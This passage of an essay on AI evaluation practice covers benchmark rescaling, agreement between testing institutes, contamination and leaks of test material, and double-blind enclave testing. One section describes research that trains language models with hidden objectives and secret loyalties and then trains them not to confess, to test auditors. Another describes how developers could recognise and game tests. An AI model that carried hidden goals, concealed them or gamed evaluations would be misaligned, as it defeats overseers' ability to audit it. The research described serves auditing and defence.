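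Corrections to a benchmark also affect the index. Epoch puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so it treats 60% as the maximum score, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% becomes about 63%. The rescaling assumes that no model got credit for a faulty problem, and it can't show whether the errors affected some models more than others. If a model has taken both versions, Epoch uses only the newer score. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but it leaves no model with scores on both versions, so the index can link them only through scores on other benchmarks.

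Epoch AI could stop past values from moving by freezing each benchmark's difficulty after the first fit, but early mistakes would then stay in the index. Refitting is better for research. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, so a revision of a few tenths of a point hardly matters. But a law that applied to every model above 160 would change in scope with each edition of the index, so it would have to name the edition or set the limit on a frozen test.

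Linking two sets of scores also requires enough overlap between them. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the institute, says that Anthropic adapted the method for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect these benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so Anthropic's scores and Epoch's are not directly comparable, even though both come from the same method.

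Epoch's scale and METR's agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The two measures used separate data then, but Epoch has since added METR's horizons to the index, so agreement between them is no longer an independent check.

### Whether one ability scale is enough

Giving each model a single ability score works better than one might expect. The scores fitted by Ho and colleagues explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. One number per model is probably adequate for tracking the field as a whole over several years.

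But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to general ability, and he called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. METR likewise found that time horizons grow at similar rates in different fields but differ in length.

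A good fit also doesn't prove that a general ability exists. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, compares two explanations for correlated scores on two sets of tasks. One general ability might be behind both sets, or two separate abilities might tend to rise together. Both explanations can produce exactly the same correlations. Developers could learn more by experiment, for example by training a model on more code and seeing whether its biology scores also rise. The distinction matters to the custodian of a shared bank because two separate abilities that have risen together so far may not continue to do so.

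Even when no task has leaked, linking goes wrong if models improve at different rates on the anchors and the rest of the test. Suppose a test covers coding and biology but all its anchors are coding tasks. If new models have improved mainly at coding, the anchors will look easier relative to the rest of the test, just as leaked anchors would. The shift will be too large, and the custodian will credit the new models with progress in biology that they haven't made.

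A custodian can check for this by linking the two versions twice, once with coding anchors and once with biology anchors. With ten anchors of each kind and 50 models, the two shifts should agree to within about 0.35 if one scale is enough. If the coding anchors give a shift of 0.4 and the biology anchors give −0.1, no single shift fits both, and the custodian should report the two subjects separately. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

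A separate scale for each subject is safer when testing dangerous capabilities, since a model could become much better at biology while its overall score barely moved. Separate scales also take more work to maintain. A bank with ten anchors in each of 12 subjects needs 120 tasks that its keepers can't freely retire, and each subject needs results from enough models of varied ability to show when an anchor has drifted.

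## Keeping evaluators comparable with one another: reference models and blind checks

Anchor tasks and rescaling keep a test's scores comparable from one year to the next, but they don't show whether a second evaluator would get the same score when giving the same tasks to the same model. The two evaluators' scores can be very far apart.

### One model, two harnesses

In a recent example involving a single evaluator, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

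The harnesses differ in what the model carries from one move to the next. The Standard harness treats every developer's models alike and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses one level at a time:

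| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two harnesses' scores is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction would convert one harness's scores into the other's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

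Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize had labelled both results, so the mistake was easy to find. If two organisations had each used a different harness and published only a score, they would have appeared to disagree about Astra.

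### Three joint exercises

Government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network that has run three exercises to compare methods. In the first, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

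| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked mathematics examples and had it reason step by step. When their results differed, they shared code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to the limit on the model's output. Correcting for these raised Singapore's score by more than six points from 89.9%. The institutes noticed the problem because they were meeting every week. An evaluator working alone could easily have published the uncorrected score.

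The SQuAD2.0 gap had a different cause, and none of the institutes had made a mistake. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two gave basic instructions.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, which looked at how results change with the language of the test. According to Korea AISI, the exercise covered two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and ten languages. Its main lessons were that scoring is partly subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic evaluation has limits.

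The third exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In one, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the other institutes judged the transcripts. Although the institutes judged the same runs, their published figures don't quite match. Canada gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1% and France gives it as 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but some annotators were more willing than others to mark a task as impossible to assess, and excluding eight such tasks from the total would be enough to produce it.

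In the other strand, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on cybersecurity tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, and agents that lost access to one tool usually found another way to do the same thing. The three institutes' baseline runs were a good opportunity to measure how closely evaluators agree when they follow the same instructions, but none of the report's three key findings is about that.

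The report also contradicts itself about which model scored lower at higher temperature, a setting that makes output more random. The detailed analysis shows Model E's average score on one benchmark falling by about 39%, but the key findings attribute the decline to Model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also attributes it to Model F. The cause is probably a swapped label, an error that can make a published result wrong even when the measurement is sound.

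### What the 2026 guidance fixes and leaves open

The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document covers existing tests scored by software or another model. Evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and scorers. They should record the prompts, the randomness and reasoning settings, the company hosting the model and whether its safeguards were on, and keep complete logs. If a model does the scoring, they should check a representative sample of its verdicts against human ones.

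The network does not ask evaluators to use the same prompts and settings for every purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt them to that model. Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would therefore be acceptable, as would all three SQuAD2.0 prompts. Evaluators who follow the guidance will provide enough information to explain a gap between their scores, but this will not remove the gap.

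One of the network's recommendations could create gaps between evaluators' scores. The network advises evaluators to set aside a few tasks for exploration, tune on 70% to 80% of the rest and report results on the remaining 20% to 30%, so that they don't tune a prompt to the questions that decide the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb. If two evaluators each randomly draw 25 final tasks from a bank of 100, and the model reliably passes half the bank, their scores will differ by 12 points or more about 40% of the time, purely because they drew different tasks. A custodian could prevent this by publishing one official split.

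UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, though it says later guidance will pay particular attention to agents. The network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough and which recommendations a small evaluator should follow first.

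It proposes no reference model, no blind check and no limit on how far two evaluators may differ. The closest it comes is to advise evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores, in case a hosting fault has weakened the model. This is a good way to find a broken set-up, but evaluators then know what score to expect, and they will probably look harder for faults when their own score is lower than when it matches.

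### How laboratories check one another

Testing laboratories look for this kind of fault through proficiency testing, and ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard for organisations that run it. A coordinator prepares a batch of samples, such as water containing a little lead, and checks that they are uniform and stable. Each laboratory measures its sample by its usual method and reports a value with an uncertainty, without knowing the right answer or the other laboratories' results. The coordinator compares each report with an assigned value, which may come from how the sample was made, from an expert laboratory or from the participants' consensus.

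A common score for the comparison is

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

Here *x* is the participant's result, *X* is the assigned value, and U_x and U_X are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, so *x* ± U_x should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The result is acceptable if E_n lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a reference model has an agreed pass rate of 0.50 with an expanded uncertainty of 0.06, and an evaluator reports 0.38 with an uncertainty of 0.08. Then

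E_n = (0.38 − 0.50) / √(0.08² + 0.06²) = −0.12 / 0.10 = −1.2

The evaluator fails, but it would have passed with the same result if it had claimed an uncertainty of 0.12, because E_n would have been about −0.9. A coordinator therefore has to check how participants calculated their uncertainties, or set a maximum uncertainty, because otherwise less precise evaluators have an advantage.

If the evaluator made about 150 independent attempts, chance alone produces an uncertainty of 0.08. At this precision, an evaluator with no fault will fail about one time in 20, and one whose method lowers the score by 12 points will pass about a third of the time. The evaluator and the coordinator would each need about 800 attempts for a gap of five points to count as a failure.

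The network's 2024 results can serve as an example, with the US scores as the assigned values. The network didn't define its ± figures, but on GSM8K they match one standard error for that test's 1,319 questions, so doubling them gives the expanded uncertainties. Singapore's E_n on GSM8K was about −3.4 before its correction and −0.1 afterwards. The UK's was about −1.0, which is at the limit, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples from the US and Singapore. If the ± figures on SQuAD2.0 are also one standard error, the UK's E_n there was −9.4.

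Even these calculations allow for too much chance variation between the participants' results. The standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, but all three institutes used the same questions, so this choice affected them equally. The right measure of uncertainty is how much results vary between repeated runs on the same tasks. This variation can be large for agents. Seah and colleagues found that Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, passing each on some attempts and failing it on others.

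### A frozen reference model

A model has a pass rate only under a particular test procedure, whereas the amount of lead in a water sample doesn't depend on how it is measured. An assigned value of 0.50 is therefore meaningful only if the coordinator also specifies the tasks, harness settings and scorer. Food laboratories have a similar problem with dietary fibre, because the amount they find depends on the method they use. They can still run proficiency tests for it by specifying the method.

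The coordinator could set the value by running the frozen model many times and having at least one other organisation repeat the work with separately written software. It then has to either send out the model's weights or host the model for everyone. Sending the weights tests more of each evaluator's set-up. The network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different companies, for example if one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Hosting the model centrally makes participation cheaper, but evaluators' own hosting faults stay hidden. Either way, the model needs open weights or the developer's permission to keep it running after the product has been withdrawn.

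The reference model should pass about half the tasks. Llama-3.1 405B was a poor choice for GSM8K in this respect, as the network acknowledged when it called the test saturated. A scorer that wrongly passes one in ten failed attempts would add five points to a true pass rate of 50%, but only 0.4 points to a true pass rate of 96%, which is probably too little for anyone to notice.

After one round, every participant knows the agreed value of 0.50, and an evaluator could adjust its harness until it gets that result. The coordinator can make this harder by sending several models with different pass rates under neutral names and changing the tasks each round. The neutral names won't fully hide the models' identities, since many models will name their developer if asked.

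### A labelled transcript for the scorer

When an evaluator fails on the reference model, E_n doesn't show which part of its procedure went wrong. Labelled transcripts, like those METR collected in MALT, test the scorer separately. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example has a sound harness, but its scorer rejects 24% of successful attempts, so it measures a true pass rate of 0.50 as 0.38. If the coordinator sends the evaluator 100 transcripts of successful attempts, the scorer will reject about 24, which is enough to find the fault.

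In the third joint exercise, the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on an average of about 23% and 28% of transcripts, according to UK AISI. Depending on the language, the rate ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In several tasks, an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. Humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it.

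The judges also classified a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They had been instructed to decide whether the user was malicious, although the organisers already knew the answer for every task. France's institute tried a shorter prompt without that question. Anyone maintaining a scorer could make the same change.

A scorer can also get the overall pass rate right while misjudging many individual attempts. In Canada's analysis of the Farsi transcripts, the weaker judge was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks. These errors partly cancel when an evaluator averages the two subjects, so a check on the reference model could miss them. The coordinator should count wrong passes and wrong failures separately for each kind of task.

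The labels have to be trustworthy too, and people disagree about some cases. For example, the annotators were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later ran a joint test on leaks during ordinary use, and cite differing opinions about tasks as one reason why human and automatic verdicts can conflict. A custodian can exclude disputed transcripts from the pass mark but still send them to evaluators to learn how each one handles them. The third exercise did include one blind element. Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main sheet so that they would not influence the human annotators. Participants had requested this change after the previous round.

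### A model with a planted flaw

Some evaluators investigate whether a model has a hidden tendency, such as favouring one country's interests, rather than measuring a pass rate. A coordinator can check these evaluators by training a model to have a particular flaw and seeing whether they find it. The coordinator knows the right answer because it trained the flaw into the model, so the check doesn't depend on another evaluator's opinion.

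Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early blind exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to write answers that would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for the user. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models give higher scores for odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams who knew nothing about the flaw then investigated the model. The three that found it could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The training data included the invented documents, so access to it probably helped a great deal. But four teams and one flaw are too few to estimate a detection rate.

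Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test much larger in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 flaws in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training the model on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

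The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Tools besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
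| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes many varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The success rate depended heavily on how the flaw was planted. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents and about 31% on models trained on conversations. A report that an evaluator "finds 58% of planted flaws" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the flaws were planted.

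The results also depended on the flaw. With chat alone, the agent found a flaw about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and one about deferring to users in 17. When it also had Petri's transcripts, it found the animal welfare flaw in 37 runs and the deference flaw in 41. Two evaluators with similar overall detection rates could therefore miss different problems, so a custodian needs a varied set of flaws and should report the results for each.

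Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare tools, and it would need changes before it could test evaluators. Its 14 flaws are public and it allows ten guesses per model, so an evaluator who submitted the same ten flaws every time would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, which matter a great deal to a developer if an evaluator wrongly accuses its model of disloyalty. A coordinator should use unpublished flaws, include some models without flaws, and ask for one verdict per model. This is practical because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their method for making the models.

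This would take quite a few models, however, because an evaluator that finds seven flaws out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### What passing would prove

A frozen reference model becomes outdated, and an evaluator who tests it well can still test a newer model badly. Models E and F gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens, so an evaluator whose harness stopped at 2.5 million would have passed a check based on them. The same harness would have badly underestimated the models that McFadyen and colleagues studied on The Last Ones, some of which were still improving at 100 million tokens. Failing on an old model is therefore much more informative than passing. The coordinator can reduce the problem by adding a newer reference model every year and by stating which kinds of test and what length of run each pass covers. Two evaluators with access to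 the same new model could also run a small shared set of tasks on it before publishing their results.

Evaluators can also agree because they share a mistake. The three institutes in the cybersecurity strand used the same version of Cybench, prepared by CAISI, so any fault in it would have affected all of them. In the other benchmark, one task told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts. Every evaluator who ran that task would have scored it too low. A coordinator who used the participants' average as the assigned value would have confirmed the error, and might have failed an evaluator who had corrected the file name. Coordinators can guard against this by including items whose right answer doesn't depend on consensus, such as planted flaws or reference solutions that the scorer must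 accept. It also helps if participants use different software, as in the first exercise, which ran the tests on both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

The most serious worry is that a common procedure would discourage evaluators from finding better ones. On SQuAD2.0, the US institute would have failed a check whose assigned value came from the other two institutes, even though its higher score was better evidence of what the model could do. In tests for dangerous capabilities, this would be the wrong incentive, because people who misuse a model won't restrict themselves to the standard prompt.

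A coordinator can avoid this by running two kinds of round. In the first, every evaluator follows a fixed procedure, and a score that is too high or too low counts as a failure. In the second, evaluators try to get the best performance from the model, and only low scores count against them. The coordinator would have to check the highest scores for cheating, which is harder when the harness preserves reasoning that the evaluator can't read, as the Provider Adapter does.

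ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Reporting both can be expensive, since the two headline runs of Astra together cost about $45,000. An evaluator who can afford only one should use a common harness to rank models, and the strongest available harness to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

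## How test material leaks, and how it can be protected

Reserve sets, planted flaws and blind samples stop working once the people or models under test have seen them. A custodian therefore has to know how material leaks and which protections it can check itself.

### Five ways out

Running a test is probably the most common way its material leaks. An evaluator who reaches a commercial model through the developer's interface sends every prompt to the developer's servers. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that 42% of the papers it covered may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, because nothing guaranteed that OpenAI wouldn't train on what users typed. In total, OpenAI's servers received 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, but the number used in training may be much smaller.

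Stored logs are the second way test material can leak. The developer may keep the prompts for months, and the evaluator keeps transcripts. A transcript contains the prompt and often a working solution, so an archive of old runs is in effect another copy of the task bank, perhaps on a less secure machine.

The contractors who write, translate and review tasks can also leak them. MLCommons binds its prompt suppliers to strict non-disclosure terms and doesn't circulate the prompts widely even within its own working groups, according to Trask and colleagues. But a writer can still keep a draft, sell a similar task to someone else, or paste a prompt into a chatbot to check the wording.

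A published solution is hard to withdraw, because deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. It can also compromise other tests that nobody leaked. Rajore and colleagues point out that some benchmarks in other languages are translations of English ones, so a model that has seen the English version may reuse its answers in the translated one. A custodian therefore can't create a secret task bank by translating an old public one.

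Finally, someone can steal the material from wherever the custodian keeps it. Until 2026 this was the least discussed of the five.

### What a leak does to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaking a test by doing it on purpose. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems with worked solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

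Models trained on text with ten or fewer copies of the test material scored about as badly as models trained on text without it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores fell to 0.04% or less in every condition they report. The models had memorized the solutions and had learned no mathematics they could apply to a slightly different problem. This is good evidence for keeping unpublished variants of every important task, not only of incident cases.

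Raising the sampling temperature is another way to check for contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, lightly contaminated models lost about half their score, while heavily contaminated ones lost up to 97.5% of theirs and fell to the level of clean models. A single random word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution, and this is more likely to happen in a long solution. The check requires control over the temperature, which some hosted models don't offer.

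A faulty scorer can also hide contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues started with widely used scoring software that accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions, so a model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%. They worked with the software's developers to correct it.

It is difficult to say what these results imply for a leading commercial model, and nobody can yet estimate how many points one leak of a task bank would add to its score. The experimental models could solve almost none of the problems without having seen them, so nearly all of their score came from memorization. A model that can already solve 80% has less to gain from a leak, and the gain is harder to detect. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, but leading developers also train on far more text, which dilutes a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra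 training on fresh text weakened the effect. The copies also included solutions, whereas an evaluator who uses a developer's interface normally reveals only the prompts.

A single copy barely changed the scores, but the models still assigned the reference solutions higher probabilities than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate a model trained on clean text could reach with any amount of computing. That estimate extrapolates a long way from five small models. If it is roughly right, the most sensitive test for a leak is to check the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which developers often don't show to evaluators.

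### How small risks accumulate

If each run of a test independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak in 50 runs is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. After 69 runs, a leak is more likely than not.

Cutting the risk per run to 0.1% would reduce the chance over 50 runs to about 5%. A protection that seems excessive for a single test can therefore make sense for a shared bank. An evaluator who runs a test once might reasonably accept a 1% risk, but the custodian has to consider the combined risk from every evaluator's runs.

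The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but often they aren't. If a developer's system saves every prompt by mistake, all the runs on that developer's models leak together. Fifty runs with one careful developer could therefore be much safer than ten runs spread across ten developers. When deciding whether to retire a task, the custodian should consider how many separate organisations have handled it as well as how often evaluators have run it.

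### Contracts, markers and logs

Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts in which the developer promises not to log their prompts. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind say such agreements have long kept outside test prompts confidential. However, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may have no way to verify that a developer is keeping its promise. A contract probably deters a large company from cheating deliberately, but it does much less to stop an engineer from switching on a diagnostic log and forgetting it, or a colleague from later adding that log to a training set. Rajore and colleagues add that even an honest developer may struggle to recognise test items among its users' messages and filter them out.

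Some custodians put conditions on downloading. OpenCyberRange asks anyone requesting its cybersecurity benchmark, *PostExploitBench*, for an institutional email address, reviews each request by hand, and forbids training models on the files or anything derived from them. This keeps out web crawlers and people who are only curious, but it can't stop an approved user from passing on a copy.

A canary string is a unique run of random characters that the custodian puts in every file of a bank. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on text that included it. This test is sensitive because the string appears in every file, so the training data of a model trained on the whole bank would contain it far more often than any single task. A custodian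 can also give each recipient a different string to identify whose copy leaked.

Canary strings don't catch every leak. Evaluators leave the string out of the prompts they send to a model, so tasks that leak through the interface carry no marker. Someone who posts a task on a forum will probably copy only the question, and a developer who wants to cheat can delete the string. Testing whether a model can complete the string is also inconclusive, because the model may have seen every task without the string, or may have learned the string from a web page about canaries.

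Without a canary, evaluators can look for signs that a model has memorized test items. They can ask it to continue an item, or show it the original wording among several paraphrases and see whether it picks the original suspiciously often. Trask and colleagues cite work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmarks in roughly half of 31 models. Rajore and colleagues warn that the paraphrase method works poorly when the paraphrases are bad, as they often are in languages other than English, and they consider no existing method foolproof.

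An exposure log, which records the tasks a custodian sent to each developer and when, limits the damage from a leak but does not prevent one. If a developer admits in June that it kept prompts from March, the custodian can look up which tasks that developer received in March and retire only those. The log cannot show where the material went after the developer received it.

Split storage means keeping the prompts, the answer key and the scorer in different places, so that a thief needs more than one of them. A stronger version encrypts the whole bank and divides the key among three organisations, any two of which can open it together. If each organisation has a 3% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance that at least two suffer one is about 0.3%, provided the risks are independent, which they may not be if all three use the same cloud company. The bigger weakness is that running a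 test requires putting the pieces together in readable form on one machine. If the model is proprietary, that machine usually belongs to the model's developer.

### What each side needs to hide

Bucknall and colleagues describe a problem of mutual privacy. A privacy problem arises when an evaluator requires information that the developer wants to keep private, or when the developer requires information that the evaluator wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when both are true.

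In practice, what each side wants to hide overlaps with what the other wants to see. The developer wants to hide its model's weights, design and training data, but the evaluator would like to inspect the training data for contamination. The evaluator wants to hide its prompts and sometimes its methods. The developer doesn't need to read the prompts, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling sensitive access safely. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the prompts.

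Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine's controls behaved. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it normally knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

They found that most proposals for secure testing protected the developer and neglected the evaluator. They attribute this partly to bargaining power, because outside tests are voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse them. They also warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and force developers to take real risks with their weights.

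There are two good objections to letting evaluators keep their tests secret. First, hidden tests get less checking. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators, or matching the amount of secrecy to the sensitivity of the subject. Second, developers know their own models best. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators better access and information. That would preserve the evaluators' independence, though they would waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

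Rajore and colleagues compare five ways of bringing a model and a secret test together. They timed three of them on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can read the weights | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Test owner, developer | Developer | Not compared |
| Open model on the test owner's machine | Test owner | Anyone | Not compared |
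| Trusted third party | Test owner, third party | Developer, third party | 0.053 |
| Secure enclave | Test owner | Developer | 0.054 |
| Cryptographic protocol | Test owner | Developer | 12.3 |

In the cryptographic protocol, the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages to compute the result together, without special hardware. For a test of 5,153 items, this increased the running time from under five minutes to more than 17 hours and required the computers to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes. The enclave added about 1% to the running time. A newer protocol may be faster, but for a large model the enclave is the only practical way to keep both secrets without trusting a third party with them.

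### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

An enclave can do this because the processor encrypts everything in its working memory with a key that is created afresh at each start and that no software can read out. The company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. But the software inside could still copy the prompts and send them somewhere, so both sides need to know exactly what is running before they hand anything over. Trask and colleagues set out a procedure for this, using an open-source program called PySyft from the non-profit OpenMined:

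1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any scoring code. They can exchange dummy versions first, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
2. **Launch.** One side rents the enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch it off, and no other privilege.
3. **Attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and its manufacturer has published a certificate vouching for that key. Each side also supplies a random number that the signed report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
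4. **Comparison with reproducible builds.** A hash proves that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which program. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can build it, compute the hash and compare. One honest person who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.
5. **Approval of the code.** Each side uploads its encrypted material and code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. Some of the code may itself be a trade secret. Its owner can black out those parts, and a checking program then confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
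6. **Release.** The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on beforehand. Its operator then shuts it down.

The last step needs as much care as the others, because a developer that received the full responses could reconstruct many of the prompts. Models often restate the question in their answers.

Even with every step in place, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. It writes the lowest layer of software, which outsiders can't rebuild, and it guards the secrets behind the signatures. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to defeat the protection. It is reasonable to rely on them not to do so when neither has much to gain.

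### Two pilots and their gaps

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had made public years before, on five rows of a public biology dataset. This showed that the parts worked together. But as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, neither side had a real secret to protect.

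The second attempt, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, did involve secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate's reserve, about subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

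Trask and colleagues report no scores and don't give the number of prompts, so the pilot provides evidence about the procedure but gives the public no evidence of how safe the model is. All the named contributors are affiliated with participating organisations, half of them with Google, so an outside attempt to break the arrangement would be more useful than another description of it.

They acknowledge its gaps. Gemini depends on Google's own code, which would have taken too much engineering to replace with open-source libraries. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of this code or restrict it to approved functions. The operating system's source is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because these include private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

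Each of these gaps might be tolerable on its own, but together they matter more because Google was the developer and also owned the cloud. The argument from collusion assumes that the cloud company has no interest in the test, but here the prompts were meant to be hidden from Google itself. There is no sign that Google looked at them, and doing so would have put its reputation at great risk. Still, the pilot reduced the evaluators' need to trust Google but did not remove it. Renting the enclave from a competitor and having somebody else verify the report would be a clear improvement and would need no new technology, though the hidden code is a harder problem.

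The pilot also ran on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models, with more than a trillion parameters, will need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them. They put the computing overhead below 5% and say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review. These delays are a problem for evaluators who get only a few days with a model before its release, unless the developer and the custodian agree on standard terms and approve most of the code in advance.

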